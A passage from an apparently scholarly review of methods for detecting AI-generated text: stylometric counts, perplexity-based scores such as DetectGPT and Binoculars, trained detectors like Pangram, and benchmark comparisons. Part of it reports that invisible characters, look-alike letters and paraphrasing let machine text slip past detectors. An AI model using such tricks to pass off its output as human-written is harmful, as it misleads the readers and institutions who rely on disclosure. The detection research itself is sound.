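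Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Trigram–Cosine Stylometric Delta*, tested several versions of Delta on Russian diary entries. The machine-written entries came from models that were either given a few examples in the prompt or trained further. The researchers scored how well each method grouped the entries on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Cosine Delta on three-word sequences scored about 0.70, the classic single-word version about 0.53, and a neural network trained for comparison about 0.28. The three-word version also separated human from machine text on the Russian benchmark RuATD.

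Massaro's counts suggest why sequences help. The ratio for four-word sequences was 0.99 for Adams and 0.76 for ChatGPT, so Adams almost never repeated one. The most common three-word sequence in the Adams excerpt occurs 22 times. ChatGPT's memoir contains "as an AI" 110 times, though a memoir about being an AI is an extreme case.

The evidence for Delta is still narrow. Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya acknowledge that they validated the method on Russian diaries and a limited set of models. Their index also measures how well a whole collection falls into groups, so it does not measure how often the method would flag a human diarist's writing as machine-generated.

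Frequency counts are harder to use on short texts, because a word that people use once in 1,000 words will usually be missing from a 200-word sample, whoever wrote it. Przystalski, Argasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Stylometry recognizes human and LLM-generated texts in short samples*, used texts of ten sentences. The human texts were Wikipedia summaries of a term. Models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and 3, Orca and Falcon wrote summaries from the term alone, and other programs shortened or rephrased texts. Classifiers built from decision trees then used counts of words, grammatical patterns and punctuation to identify the source. Their accuracy on pairs of sources ranged from 79% to 100%, including 98% for Wikipedia against GPT-4. With seven sources at once, they reached a Matthews correlation of 0.87, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

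Combining many features evidently compensates for the small sample. But every text was an encyclopaedia entry, and Wikipedia's editors follow house conventions that a classifier can learn. Przystalski and colleagues found that some of the useful features were typical of encyclopaedic writing in general, and limited their conclusion to a "well-defined text type".

### Which counts hold up across models and domains

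Shan and colleagues set out to find features that keep working when the model and the kind of text change. They had eight open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and GPT-OSS families each write about 1,000 texts in each of five domains: Wikipedia articles, WikiHow guides, scientific abstracts, Reddit answers and Reddit stories. They compared these with about 5,000 human texts on 14 features:

- type-token ratio, lexical density, entropy, burstiness and the share of long words
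- the number of words, the number of sentences, average sentence length and the depth of the deepest sentence structure
- the shares of vowels, consonants and punctuation marks, and two readability formulas

A logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a probability, correctly classified 91.7% of texts when all models and domains were mixed. Its accuracy was 93 to 96% within single domains. For single models it was 92 to 99%, except for GPT-OSS 120B, the largest model in the set, where it was 79.5%.

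The generated texts averaged about two standard deviations higher than the human texts in type-token ratio and one standard deviation higher in entropy. Shan and colleagues also shuffled one feature at a time and measured how much the classifier's accuracy fell. The type-token ratio was among the five most important features in 13 of their 14 test conditions, and entropy was in 12. Most other features mattered only for certain models or domains.

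GPT-OSS 120B was again the exception, since shuffling the type-token ratio did not make the classifier less accurate and burstiness mattered most. Training on one domain at a time raised accuracy for this model to 84% on abstracts and 96% on stories, so part of the difficulty came from applying one rule to very different kinds of text.

Differences in length could have produced some of these results, because Shan and colleagues measured diversity with the plain type-token ratio, which is normally higher in shorter texts. But accuracy fell by less than a point when they removed the two features that measure length directly. When they divided the texts into four groups by length and trained a classifier on each group, accuracy stayed between 90 and 95%, and the type-token ratio was always the most important feature. A difference in length alone is also unlikely to explain why both the type-token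 ratio and entropy were higher in generated text, because shorter texts normally have lower entropy. These two findings are not independent, however, since both measures come from the same word counts, and at a fixed length a text with more different words will usually have higher entropy.

Temperature had little effect on detection accuracy. Shan and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer 1,000 prompts at three temperatures, and accuracy was 82.2% at 0.3, 80.7% at 0.7 and 79.5% at 1.0. The type-token ratio ranked first at all three. These results look much steadier than those for perplexity, but the texts were still generated with top-p sampling, so the test does not cover completely unadjusted sampling.

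In the main experiment, the classifier scored 97.8% on the same model at temperature 0.7, which is 17 points higher than in the temperature test. Shan and colleagues warn that the two results are not directly comparable because the temperature test used fewer prompts, but the gap is large for a classifier with only 14 features. It also makes it harder to interpret another small test, in which the method scored 82.1% on Gemini-3-Flash and 78.6% on GPT-5.4-mini. Those commercial models may be harder to recognise, or the smaller tests may give lower scores.

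### What editing does to the counts

Three of the models revised 980 human texts under 31 instructions, such as "Paraphrase this", each at three target strengths, producing the study's 273,420 edited texts. Shan and colleagues expressed each change as Cohen's d, the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. Editing slightly raised the type-token ratio (+0.24) and lowered entropy (−0.28), whereas generated text was higher on both. Shan and colleagues conclude that AI-edited text is not a weaker version of AI-generated text.

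Their own breakdown by type of editing suggests that length explains part of this:

| Instruction | Number of words | Type-token ratio | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make it more concise | −0.70 | +0.80 | −0.61 |
| Make it clearer | −0.47 | +0.66 | −0.17 |
| Paraphrase | −0.42 | +0.62 | −0.10 |
| Improve the flow | −0.41 | +0.64 | −0.08 |
| Improve the structure | −0.38 | +0.49 | −0.06 |
| Change the tone | −0.27 | +0.49 | +0.12 |
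| Correct the grammar | +0.03 | −0.30 | +0.03 |
| Add detail | +0.19 | +0.07 | +0.47 |

The more an instruction shortened the text, the more entropy fell. Shortening would raise the type-token ratio and lower entropy whether a person or a model did it, and the length checks described above covered generated text, not edited text. GPT-OSS 120B kept the number of words almost constant when it edited, and its edits raised entropy by 0.44. So editing may move a text in the same direction as generation when length stays the same.

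The large fall in content words is more doubtful. Shan and colleagues report a change in lexical density of −3.10 in their main analysis, but their appendix gives changes between −0.01 and +0.45 for the eight types of editing, and between −0.56 and +1.04 for the five domains. No average of those values could be close to −3.10. Until someone resolves the contradiction, a detector should not rely on a drop in content words as a sign of editing.

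At a strict threshold, the 14 features miss most edited texts. With the threshold set to flag 5% of human texts, they caught 91% of the generated texts but only 34% of the edited ones. At a false positive rate of 1%, the figures were 80% and 17.5%. A classifier that sorted texts into human, edited and generated labelled 32% of the edited texts as human and only 5.5% as generated. EditLens, the neural detector trained on editing, caught 91% of edited texts at the 5% false positive rate. Its input is the words themselves, so it can use differences that the 14 features don't measure, such as "notably" being 27 times as common in edited text as in human text.

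### A test with 284 features

In *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) searched more broadly for features that transfer. They extended MAGE, a public collection in which models continue the first 30 words of a human text, to 30 models and ten domains. They computed 284 features in eleven groups, including grammar, emotion, readability and names, and trained a linear classifier on them.

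The detector reached a macro F1 of 83.2% on familiar models and domains. Macro F1 combines missed texts and false labels into a score for each class, then averages the scores for the human and machine classes. On four new domains, with machine text by GPT-4 and the much newer GPT-5.6-sol, the detector reached 81.1%. Longformer, a neural network trained on the same texts, scored higher on the familiar material (90.7%) but lower on the new material (70.3%).

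Next they removed one group at a time and retrained. Removing the group they call lexical richness lowered the score by 14 points on familiar material and 24 on new material. Removing any other group lowered it by at most 1.5 points. Lexical richness consists of three features: the type-token ratio, lexical density and the number of words in a text that occur nowhere else in the same part of the dataset. A classifier with only these three scored 89.4% on the new domains, better than the one with all 284. The other features had apparently led the full classifier to learn details of its training domains that did not apply to the new ones.

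This is strong evidence that something in these three numbers transfers, but it may not be variety of vocabulary. None of them corrects fully for text length, and the human and machine texts could differ enormously in length. In one pair that El Attar and colleagues print, the human news report has 978 words and punctuation marks and a type-token ratio of 0.28, while the continuation by Llama 13B has 160 and a ratio of 0.68. Because the lengths differ so much, these ratios don't show which writer had the more varied vocabulary. Repeating the test with every text cut to the same length would show how much of the signal remains. The count of unique words also depends on which other texts are in the collection, which is a drawback when judging a single essay.

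The average also conceals large differences between domains. Against GPT-5.6-sol, the full classifier scored 99% on CNN news but 44% on summaries of dialogues.

### Is machine text more or less varied?

All but two of the lexical diversity studies in Terčon and Dobrovoljc's survey found less diversity in machine text than in human text, but Shan and colleagues found more. These findings conflict for at least four reasons.

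Most of the surveyed studies used GPT-3.5, and the models have changed since then. Kendro and colleagues note that older models often scored below people on word variety and newer ones above them. They cite a study by Wen and Laporte in which stories by GPT-3.5 were less varied than human ones and stories by GPT-4 were more varied. In their own experiment, 240 people and four versions of ChatGPT wrote essays on the same question. ChatGPT's essays were more varied on all six measures, including the moving-window ratio, and the two newest versions, o4-mini and 4.5, differed most from people. Version 4.5 wrote the shortest essays of the four, but the moving window removes most of the advantage that shorter texts have.

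*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports higher type-token ratios for machine text in every dataset it examined. Shorter texts tend to have higher ratios, so without a correction for length, a result like this could simply mean that the machine texts were shorter.

The choice of human writers can also reverse the result. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) compared 18 recent models with human emails, blogs, tweets and chat messages written before ChatGPT. Every model had a higher average MTLD than the people in all four domains. The gap was widest where the human texts were shortest, which Roongta and colleagues suspect is partly an effect of length. Human and model texts were closest in length for emails, where the models scored between 107 and 150 and the people scored 101.5. But the human emails were written by employees of the energy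 company Enron about their daily business, while the models were given different, invented tasks. Professional writers might well score higher than the models. Kendro and colleagues recruited their essay writers online, and found no reliable difference in variety by education or between native and non-native speakers.

Finally, a model can vary its words within each text and still use a small vocabulary overall. Suppose a model writes ten texts of 100 words, never repeating a word within a text but using the same 100 words each time. Each text has a type-token ratio of 1, but the collection has a ratio of 0.1. If ten people each write 100 words using 80 different ones, and no two people share a word, both ratios are 0.8. Real writing shows a similar but far less extreme pattern. In samples of 25,000 sentences, Zamaraeva and colleagues found that human news writers used roughly twice as many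 dictionary entries as any single model. When they pooled the models' output and drew a sample of the same size, it contained more entries than the human sample. Pooling does not always close the gap, since Massaro's collection mixed several models and still had far fewer different words than the human one. In *SlopBench*, Mistral Large's vocabulary was about average for the models tested, yet it had by far the strongest tendency to begin repeated answers to the same task with the same five words.

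A rule that treats a limited vocabulary as a sign of machine authorship would therefore often mistake a single text by a current model for human writing, though it may still work on a large collection of texts from one model.

Even a correct measure of variety may add little to a detector that already uses predictability. In *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection*, Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026) added 26 style features to such a system for English and Spanish. Lexical diversity helped most, but once the system used predictability, the gain was no larger than the variation between runs with different random seeds.

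## Measuring how predictable a text is to a language model

Researchers usually measure a text's predictability as perplexity. They run the text through a language model, called the scoring model, and record the probability it gives each token after reading the tokens before it. For a text of L tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/L) × Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

The logarithms are natural ones. Two texts of four tokens show the arithmetic:

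| Probabilities of the four tokens | Product | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 1/64 | 1.04 | 2.8 |
| 0.5, 0.05, 0.25, 0.02 | 1/8,000 | 2.25 | 9.5 |

A perplexity of 2.8 means that predicting the text was, on average, as hard as choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. The last token of the second text supplies 44% of its log-perplexity, so one unlikely word can greatly raise the perplexity of a short text. Perplexity also depends on the scoring model and how it divides text into tokens, which makes values from different models hard to compare.

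### Why machine text tends to score low

Developers train a language model by minimising its log-perplexity on human text. The model then writes by drawing from the predictions it learned, and trimming and post-training usually push it further towards likely tokens. The resulting text is usually predictable to other models too. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, suspect that this is because current models are built almost identically and learned largely from the same web pages. They also note that a perfect model of human language would, by definition, be impossible to detect.

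Machine text can have much lower perplexity than human text. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) used small, old models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families to measure the perplexity of human and machine answers in two collections. The median perplexity of the machine answers was 0.24 to 0.45 times that of the human answers, and perplexity alone gave an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.93 in most conditions. The largest GPT-2 was slightly better than the smallest on one collection and slightly worse on the other.

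Human text can also score low. A famous text appears so often in training data that a model can predict nearly every word, and a recipe or legal notice leaves few choices open at each word. Writers with a smaller English vocabulary may also choose more predictable words. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), an essay on the mathematics of detection, discusses a study by Liang and colleagues of essays that non-native speakers wrote for the TOEFL language test. The essays that all seven detectors labelled as machine-written had significantly lower perplexity. *Who Wrote This?* also describes a study in which detectors developed specifically for graduate admission tests showed no disadvantage for non-native writers. A low score is therefore evidence of machine writing only when compared with the scores of people writing the same kind of text.

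### Ranks instead of probabilities

Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), in *GLTR*, looked at where each token stands in the scoring model's list of predictions. If "plan" is the likeliest continuation, its rank is 1, whether its probability is 0.9 or 0.1. Their program colours a word green if it ranks in the top 10, yellow in the top 100, red in the top 1,000 and purple below that. The share of words in each colour can also serve as input to a classifier. Later studies often reduce the ranks to a single number, the average log-rank:

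log-rank = (1/L) × Σ log rank(token i)

Gehrmann and colleagues took 50 articles from each of three machine and three human sources, and repeatedly trained a classifier on four of the sources and tested it on the other two. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.87 using the four colour shares, 0.71 using average probability, and 0.63 using plain word counts. The human texts used words from outside the language model's top 100 predictions about 2.4 times as often as the machine texts. The colours also helped a group of 35 students, who judged 54% of texts correctly without them and 72% with them.

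The method assumes that the generator favours likely words, and the test material fitted this assumption well. Two of the three machine sources were GPT-2 texts, one sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and the other from only the 40 most likely tokens, so low-ranked words were bound to be scarce. Gehrmann and colleagues also warn that a hidden prompt could change the results. An unusual subject brings low-ranked words into a text whether a person or a machine wrote it, and a score based on a fixed standard cannot account for that.

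### Comparing a text with altered versions of itself

*DetectGPT* replaced the fixed standard with slightly altered copies of the text being tested. A second model, T5, rewrites random two-word stretches until it has replaced about 15% of the words, and the process produces 100 such copies. The score is the average drop in log-probability:

d = log p(text) − average of log p(altered copies)

A model's own text consists of words to which the model gave high probability, so most replacements make the text less likely. People choose words without regard to the model's probabilities, so replacing their words may make the text more or less likely. The literature calls the score "curvature" because machine text tends to sit near a peak in log-probability and human text on a slope. Dividing d by the standard deviation of the copies' log-probabilities improves the AUROC by about 0.02. If a text has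 a log-probability of −50 and its copies average −62 with a standard deviation of 4, d is 12 and the score is 12 ÷ 4 = 3.

In the original experiments, the models continued the first 30 tokens of human texts, and each model scored its own output. For news written by GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.95, compared with 0.81 for log-rank, the best earlier method. Averaged over five models, the improvement was 0.10 for news, 0.05 for Wikipedia paragraphs and 0.01 for stories, where simpler scores already did well.

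The method has two practical drawbacks. Scoring 100 copies is slow, and accuracy falls when the scoring model is not the one that wrote the text. For a commercial model whose probabilities are not public, a detector has to use a substitute. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, measured the cost of this with GPT-Neo as the substitute:

| AUROC, averaged over news, stories and medical answers | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
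|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| DetectGPT | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.96 | 0.91 |

With a substitute model, DetectGPT did worse than the simple average it was meant to improve on.

### Alternatives for each token

Fast-DetectGPT keeps the idea of comparing a text with alternatives but no longer rewrites it. At each position, it considers the other tokens that could have come next, always keeping the original text before that point. The scoring model has already computed their probabilities while reading the text once, so no copies are needed. The score is

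d = (log p(text) − μ) ÷ σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability of the alternatives.

Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 at some position and another token 0.1. The expected log-probability there is 0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1 = −0.33. If the text contains the likelier token, its log-probability is −0.11, which adds 0.22 to the top line of the formula. If it contains the other token, it adds −1.98. At a position with hundreds of plausible tokens, an improbable one lowers the sum much less, because the expected log-probability is already low.

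Bao and colleagues point out that when one model is used for both roles, this numerator is the sum of two older scores, the text's log-probability and its predictive entropy. Predictive entropy is the model's average uncertainty about the next token, and it differs from the entropy of the text's word counts.

The example also shows why a score of zero is not a natural boundary between human and machine text. If a program samples from the scoring model with no adjustment, the likelier token appears nine times as often as the other, and 9 × 0.22 cancels the 1.98, so the text would score about zero on average. Bao and colleagues found that machine texts typically scored near 3 and human texts near 0 in their experiments, but both scores can change with the scoring models and the sampling method. This helps explain how changing only the sampling method could reverse some detectors' results in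 the experiments of Dubois and colleagues.

Fast-DetectGPT took about 4 minutes to process a set of news texts from five models, while DetectGPT took about 22 hours. When the source model was available for scoring, Fast-DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.989, compared with 0.955 for DetectGPT. When its threshold was set to flag 1% of human-written stories, it caught 87% of ChatGPT's stories. Bao and colleagues don't determine which model is the best substitute when the source model is unavailable, and they expect that no single one will cover every language and domain.

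### Dividing by the surprise the models expected

Binoculars, the detector that Hans and colleagues developed, makes a similar correction with two related models. They started from the problem that a detector doesn't have the prompt that produced a text. If someone asks GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the word "capybara" in the answer is predictable from the request, but without the request the answer is highly surprising. Its log-perplexity was 2.20, above the average for both human and machine texts, so a detector based on perplexity would attribute it to a person, as DetectGPT did.

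The correction is called cross-perplexity. At every position, each of the two models predicts the next token, and the formula measures how surprising the first model's predictions are to the second, on average:

log cross-perplexity = −(1/L) × Σ over positions Σ over tokens v of p₁(v) × log p₂(v)

If the first model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the second gives them 0.8 and 0.2, that position contributes −0.5 × log 0.8 − 0.5 × log 0.2 = 0.92. The actual next token plays no part in this sum, although it does become context for the positions after it. The Binoculars score is

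B = log-perplexity ÷ log cross-perplexity

Here are two invented texts with the same perplexity:

| | Log-perplexity | Log cross-perplexity | Ratio | Flagged at a threshold of 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.10 | No |
| Text 2 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 0.73 | Yes |

Text 1 is more surprising than the models' predictions implied at those points, which suggests a human author. The subject of Text 2 allows many continuations, but its author kept choosing fairly likely ones. The capybara answer resembles Text 2, with a ratio of 0.73, well below the threshold of 0.901 that Hans and colleagues used for all kinds of text.

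Binoculars used the open model Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version as the pair. With the threshold set to flag only one in 10,000 human texts, it caught over 90% of ChatGPT's news articles, stories and student essays, without training on any of ChatGPT's writing. It correctly classified 99.67% of essays by learners of English, and correcting their grammar made no difference. Those essays came from a website where learners ask for feedback, so the result does not directly overturn the findings on TOEFL essays. In Urdu and other languages that Falcon handles badly, Binoculars seldom flagged human text but missed much of the machine text.

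Dividing by cross-perplexity does not solve the problem of memorised text, because the score measures whether a language model could plausibly have produced a text, and a model can plausibly produce one it has memorised. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and three of the eleven famous texts that Hans and colleagues tested were classified as machine-written. Strings of random tokens scored about 1.35, further from machine text than the human average of about 1.

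### The shape of a text inside a model

*Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2023) uses a model's internal representation of a text, whereas the previous scores use the model's predictions. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in context, so a text of 300 tokens becomes 300 points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The points spread out in only some of the possible directions, and the intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent directions they use. A crumpled sheet of paper, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of two even though it occupies three-dimensional space.

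To estimate it, a program draws random subsets of the points and joins each subset with the shortest possible network of lines. On a logarithmic scale, the total length of the lines grows with the number of points at some slope κ, and the dimension is

d = 1 ÷ (1 − κ)

A slope of 0.889 gives a dimension of 9, and a slope of 0.867 gives 7.5. Human texts in several European languages averaged about 9, and machine texts averaged about 1.5 lower.

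At a false positive rate of 1%, the method caught only 40% of Wikipedia-style texts by GPT-3.5, but its accuracy changed little between domains. When Tulchinskii and colleagues trained it on one of three domains and tested it on another, accuracy stayed between 77 and 86%, while a trained neural network fell from about 99% to between 39 and 69%. The dimension estimate is unreliable on short texts, and machine text generated at a high temperature can have a higher dimension than human text.

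Later work weakens the case for a single threshold. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva et al., 2025) found average dimensions of 7.5 to 8 for scientific and technical writing and 9 to 10.5 for essays, discussions and fiction. This difference between genres is larger than the original gap between human and machine text, so a threshold that suits fiction would flag many human-written scientific abstracts as machine-generated. The paper also cites research that found a smaller gap between human and machine text for newer models.

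The dimension may still provide information that perplexity does not, because Pedashenko and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two after controlling for length. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues, 2026) examines a different dimension, that of the region around a whole excerpt among thousands of others. This dimension partly overlapped with perplexity, with correlations of up to 0.49.

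### How the scores perform now

Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT are still standard baselines, but their results vary widely with the test material. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* ran Binoculars on 16 test sets and found AUROCs ranging from 0.97 to 0.49, where 0.5 is chance. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) tested both methods on ten collections of scientific abstracts, introductions and peer reviews. Binoculars had macro F1 scores of 0.70 to 0.92, and Fast-DetectGPT scored higher on all ten collections, with 0.79 to 0.998.

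A detector's performance can vary even when the generator and the kind of text stay the same. *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit for running detectors, includes two comparisons in which Fast-DetectGPT scored stories by GPT-4o, with an AUROC of 0.83 in one and 0.99 in the other. A published figure is therefore a poor guide to new material unless the prompts, sampling settings and scoring models are also similar.

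Most of these scores are simple averages over the tokens, which treats every token as equally informative. Combining the tokens differently can improve the scores. In *Multi-Level Contextual Token Relation Modeling for Machine-Generated Text Detection*, Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores and that scores fluctuate most at the beginning of a text, where the scoring model has little context. They derived both patterns mathematically for a simplified one-layer model and then observed them in real texts.

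Human texts show similar patterns, so the patterns alone don't show that a machine wrote the text, but they help separate signal from noise. Wu and colleagues' method adjusts each token's score based on its neighbours before combining the scores. It adds a second signal based on how stable the scores are over the rest of the text. They report substantial gains on unfamiliar models and domains, with little extra computing time.

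### Setting a threshold for web text

A website that screens posts has to keep false flags rare, so *NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) compares detectors at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It uses RAID, a 2024 benchmark with eight kinds of text, including news, recipes, poetry, reviews and Reddit posts. It sets each threshold on 3,000 human texts and no machine text. At a 0.1% rate, about three of those texts lie above the threshold, so its position depends on a handful of unusual writers.

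Cui and colleagues checked the result on another 7,521 human texts. A detector passed if its false positive rate was probably no more than 1% in every section, judged by the upper limit of a 95% confidence bound. They then measured how many of 600 machine texts it caught, most of which had been altered in some way, for example by misspelling or paraphrasing:

| Method, with Falcon-7B as the scoring pair | Machine texts caught | Human texts flagged, of 7,521 | Passed in every section? |
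|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 14.5% | 8 | No |
| Log-rank | 13.0% | 5 | Yes |
| Binoculars | 41.3% | 7 | Yes |
| Binoculars, text cleaned first | 50.5% | 7 | Yes |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 60.3% | 21 | No |
| NormDetect | 55.5% | 8 | Yes |

Average log-probability, which is another form of perplexity, missed about six in every seven machine texts in RAID, despite an AUROC of around 0.9 on question-and-answer collections. Binoculars caught 75.5% of the unaltered machine texts, well below the 90% in its original tests, even though the threshold here allowed ten times as many false positives. RAID is a harder test because its texts come from eleven generators and four sampling settings.

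"Cleaned" means that a program replaced look-alike letters from other alphabets and removed invisible characters. Such characters break words into unfamiliar tokens, which raises the perplexity, but readers do not notice them. Binoculars caught only 2 to 4% of the machine texts that contained them. After cleaning, it caught 56 to 62% of the same texts and flagged no additional human texts.

NormDetect starts from the cleaned Binoculars score. For each section of the website, it adds a small classifier with eight inputs, including the perplexity, the cross-perplexity, how much each varies from token to token, and the length. It puts the classifier and Binoculars scores on the same scale, then combines them with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Cui and colleagues chose these weights by testing several on their training texts and rejecting any that flagged more than 0.5% of the human-written ones. Unlike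 most probability scores, the method needs labelled examples, and Cui and colleagues trained its classifiers on 5,692 of them.

Fast-DetectGPT's figure is higher mostly because its threshold was looser in practice. It flagged 0.28% of the new human texts, nearly three times the intended rate, and exceeded the limit on poetry and Reddit posts. When Cui and colleagues relaxed NormDetect's threshold until it flagged 21 human texts, as Fast-DetectGPT had, the two methods caught almost equal shares of the machine text. DeBERTa, a trained neural network, caught 82.8% and flagged only seven human texts, but it also failed the test. The test is strict for small sections such as the 521 human reviews, where two false flags are enough to exceed the limit.

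The scoring pair mattered more than any of these refinements. Cui and colleagues replaced Falcon-7B with the much newer Gemma-4-12B and set new thresholds in the same way. The share of machine texts caught fell from 50.5% to 1.3% for cleaned Binoculars and from 60.3% to 0.2% for Fast-DetectGPT. NormDetect did better, at about 14%, but still lost most of its detection power. A better language model is not always a better scoring model, and researchers have begun to test the choice. *SPADE* (2026), for example, runs both Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT with Falcon, LLaMA-3.1 and Qwen3 pairs.

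## Choosing between measured features, trained detectors and language models as judges

Someone who does not want to rely on a probability score can count features, use a trained detector or ask a general-purpose language model. These options differ in accuracy, price, upkeep and how much a user can check.

### How far counts go on their own

In *SV-Detect*, Vishnyakov and Gaintseva (2026) measured how much better a full detector performs than simple counts on the same data. Their detector feeds a text through GPT-Neo and records the model's internal numbers at each layer, or stage of its computation. It uses labelled examples to find the direction in which machine texts differ from human ones at each layer. A logistic regression then combines a new text's alignments with these directions into one score.

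The researchers looked up the tokens most closely associated with the directions to see what the directions represented. In four language models, tokens on the machine side included "endeavors", "utilization" and "utilizing", while those on the human side were more casual. The researchers then wrote search patterns for such surface markers, counted the matches in each text and trained another logistic regression on the counts alone.

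The counts had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.82 on MIRAGE, a benchmark of generated, polished and rewritten text, and 0.88 to 0.91 on DetectRL, which covers four domains and four older model families. The full detector reached at least 0.998 on DetectRL. Given one human and one machine-generated text, a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 ranks them in the wrong order one time in ten, compared with one in 500 at 0.998. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva report that the full detector gains 13 to 24 points over the counts, but that range can only hold for MIRAGE, because the counts were already within 12 points of a perfect score on DetectRL.

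This probably underestimates what counting can do. The search patterns covered surface markers rather than sentence structure, and the MIRAGE training material was only 500 human passages and GPT-3.5's polished versions of them. Shan and colleagues reached 0.97 with 14 features, though only for fully generated text.

### How a trained detector learns

Pangram is a commercial detector from the American company Pangram Labs. Emi and Spero (2024) explain how the company trained an early version in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*. The company started with about 28 million human documents, all from 2021 or earlier, so that hardly any could contain machine text.

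The machine texts had to match the human texts in topic and length. Otherwise, a neural network could, for example, separate 80-word human café reviews from 500-word machine essays without learning anything about style. Emi and Spero therefore had language models write a counterpart, or "mirror", for individual human texts. For a review, the prompt gave the name of the business, the star rating and the length. For an essay, the model first suggested a title for the original and then wrote a new essay of about the same length under that title. Emi and Spero also removed openings such as "Sure, here is an essay", because the network might otherwise rely on them alone.

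Adding more random pairs stopped helping at around 40,000 texts per domain, and accuracy stayed below 98% even with a million texts. Emi and Spero suspect that most texts were too easy to teach the network much. The usual measure of error in training is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the right answer. If the network gives a human text a 99% chance of being human, the error is 0.01 and the network barely changes. The error would be 2.3, about 230 times as large, if it gave the text only a 10% chance.

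So they went looking for difficult texts, a method called hard negative mining. They ran the partly trained network over the whole pool of human documents and picked out texts that it wrongly flagged. A language model wrote a mirror for each of these, and both versions went into the training set. Then they retrained the network and repeated the process until it stopped improving. Four million human documents stayed out of training, to measure false positives:

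| Domain | Human texts flagged before mining | After mining |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 5.34% | 0.05% |
| Reviews | 1.81% | 0.02% |
| Scientific papers | 1.54% | 0.04% |
| English learners' writing | 1.44% | 0.01% |
| Student writing | 0.75% | 0.04% |
| All domains, weighted | 2.29% | 0.02% |

The figure for student writing is doubtful. Emi and Spero had too few student texts to mine, and their claim that performance on student writing did not change contradicts their table. Their email test shows why the training domains matter. A version trained without email flagged 0.8% of the messages in the Enron collection. After training on most of that collection, it made no errors on 1,000 held-out messages.

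The company has changed the detector several times since. Thai (2026), in *Introducing Pangram 3.2*, describes a version built on the design of EditLens, which catches more machine text at the same false positive rate. In *Pangram 4 Technical Report*, Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues (2026) report a false positive rate of 0.0041%, a miss rate of 0.34% and an AUROC of 0.9916. These numbers cannot all describe the same score on the same texts, because a score that catches 99.66% of machine texts with almost no false positives must have an AUROC of at least 0.996.

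### Tests by outsiders

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared Pangram with two other commercial detectors, OriginalityAI and GPTZero, and with an open detector based on RoBERTa. Their 1,992 passages covered news, blogs, novels, résumés and two kinds of review. The machine texts came from four then-current models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.

Jabarian and Imas propose comparing detectors under a "policy cap". The user decides what false positive rate is tolerable, adjusts every detector's threshold to stay within it, and compares how much machine text each one catches. At a cap of 0.5%, or five false flags per 1,000 human texts, only Pangram still detected machine text accurately. It made almost no false positives or false negatives on medium-length and long passages, and slightly more on short ones. It also remained largely accurate on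 texts of under 50 words, for which they consider OriginalityAI and GPTZero unsuitable. On the whole set, GPTZero had fewer false positives than OriginalityAI, but OriginalityAI had the higher AUROC. The open detector did so badly that Jabarian and Imas advise against using it where mistakes have serious consequences.

Fitting a detector's threshold to the same passages used to test it makes the detector look somewhat more accurate than it is. A collection of this size is also too small to confirm a false positive rate as low as Pangram 4's 0.0041%, or about one in 24,000 human texts.

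*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports a larger test on 20,100 web pages from a control period, when machine text should be almost absent. Pangram 4 flagged two of them, while an open detector flagged 1,593. Pangram was weaker outside English, where it caught 71% of the machine texts in a benchmark, but the open detector caught only 36%. Epoch AI tested detectors on passages that well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists had published before 2022. The detectors rarely flagged human writing but sometimes missed machine text that imitated real authors.

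According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the documentation for Pangram 4.1 excludes AI translations and reference sections from what the detector can judge, and warns of errors when software extracts text from a PDF. A student's thesis uploaded as a PDF with a long bibliography could run into the last two problems.

### General-purpose models as judges

Earlier researchers mostly gave up on asking language models whether a text was machine-generated, because the models tended to favour one answer and did worse than trained detectors. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tried again with current models. Each model received one document and one prompt, with no examples, tools or web access. It had to list its observations, each with a quotation, name the deciding factor, and then estimate what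 share of the ideas and what share of the wording came from AI. Desai and colleagues counted a share of 0.5 or more as AI.

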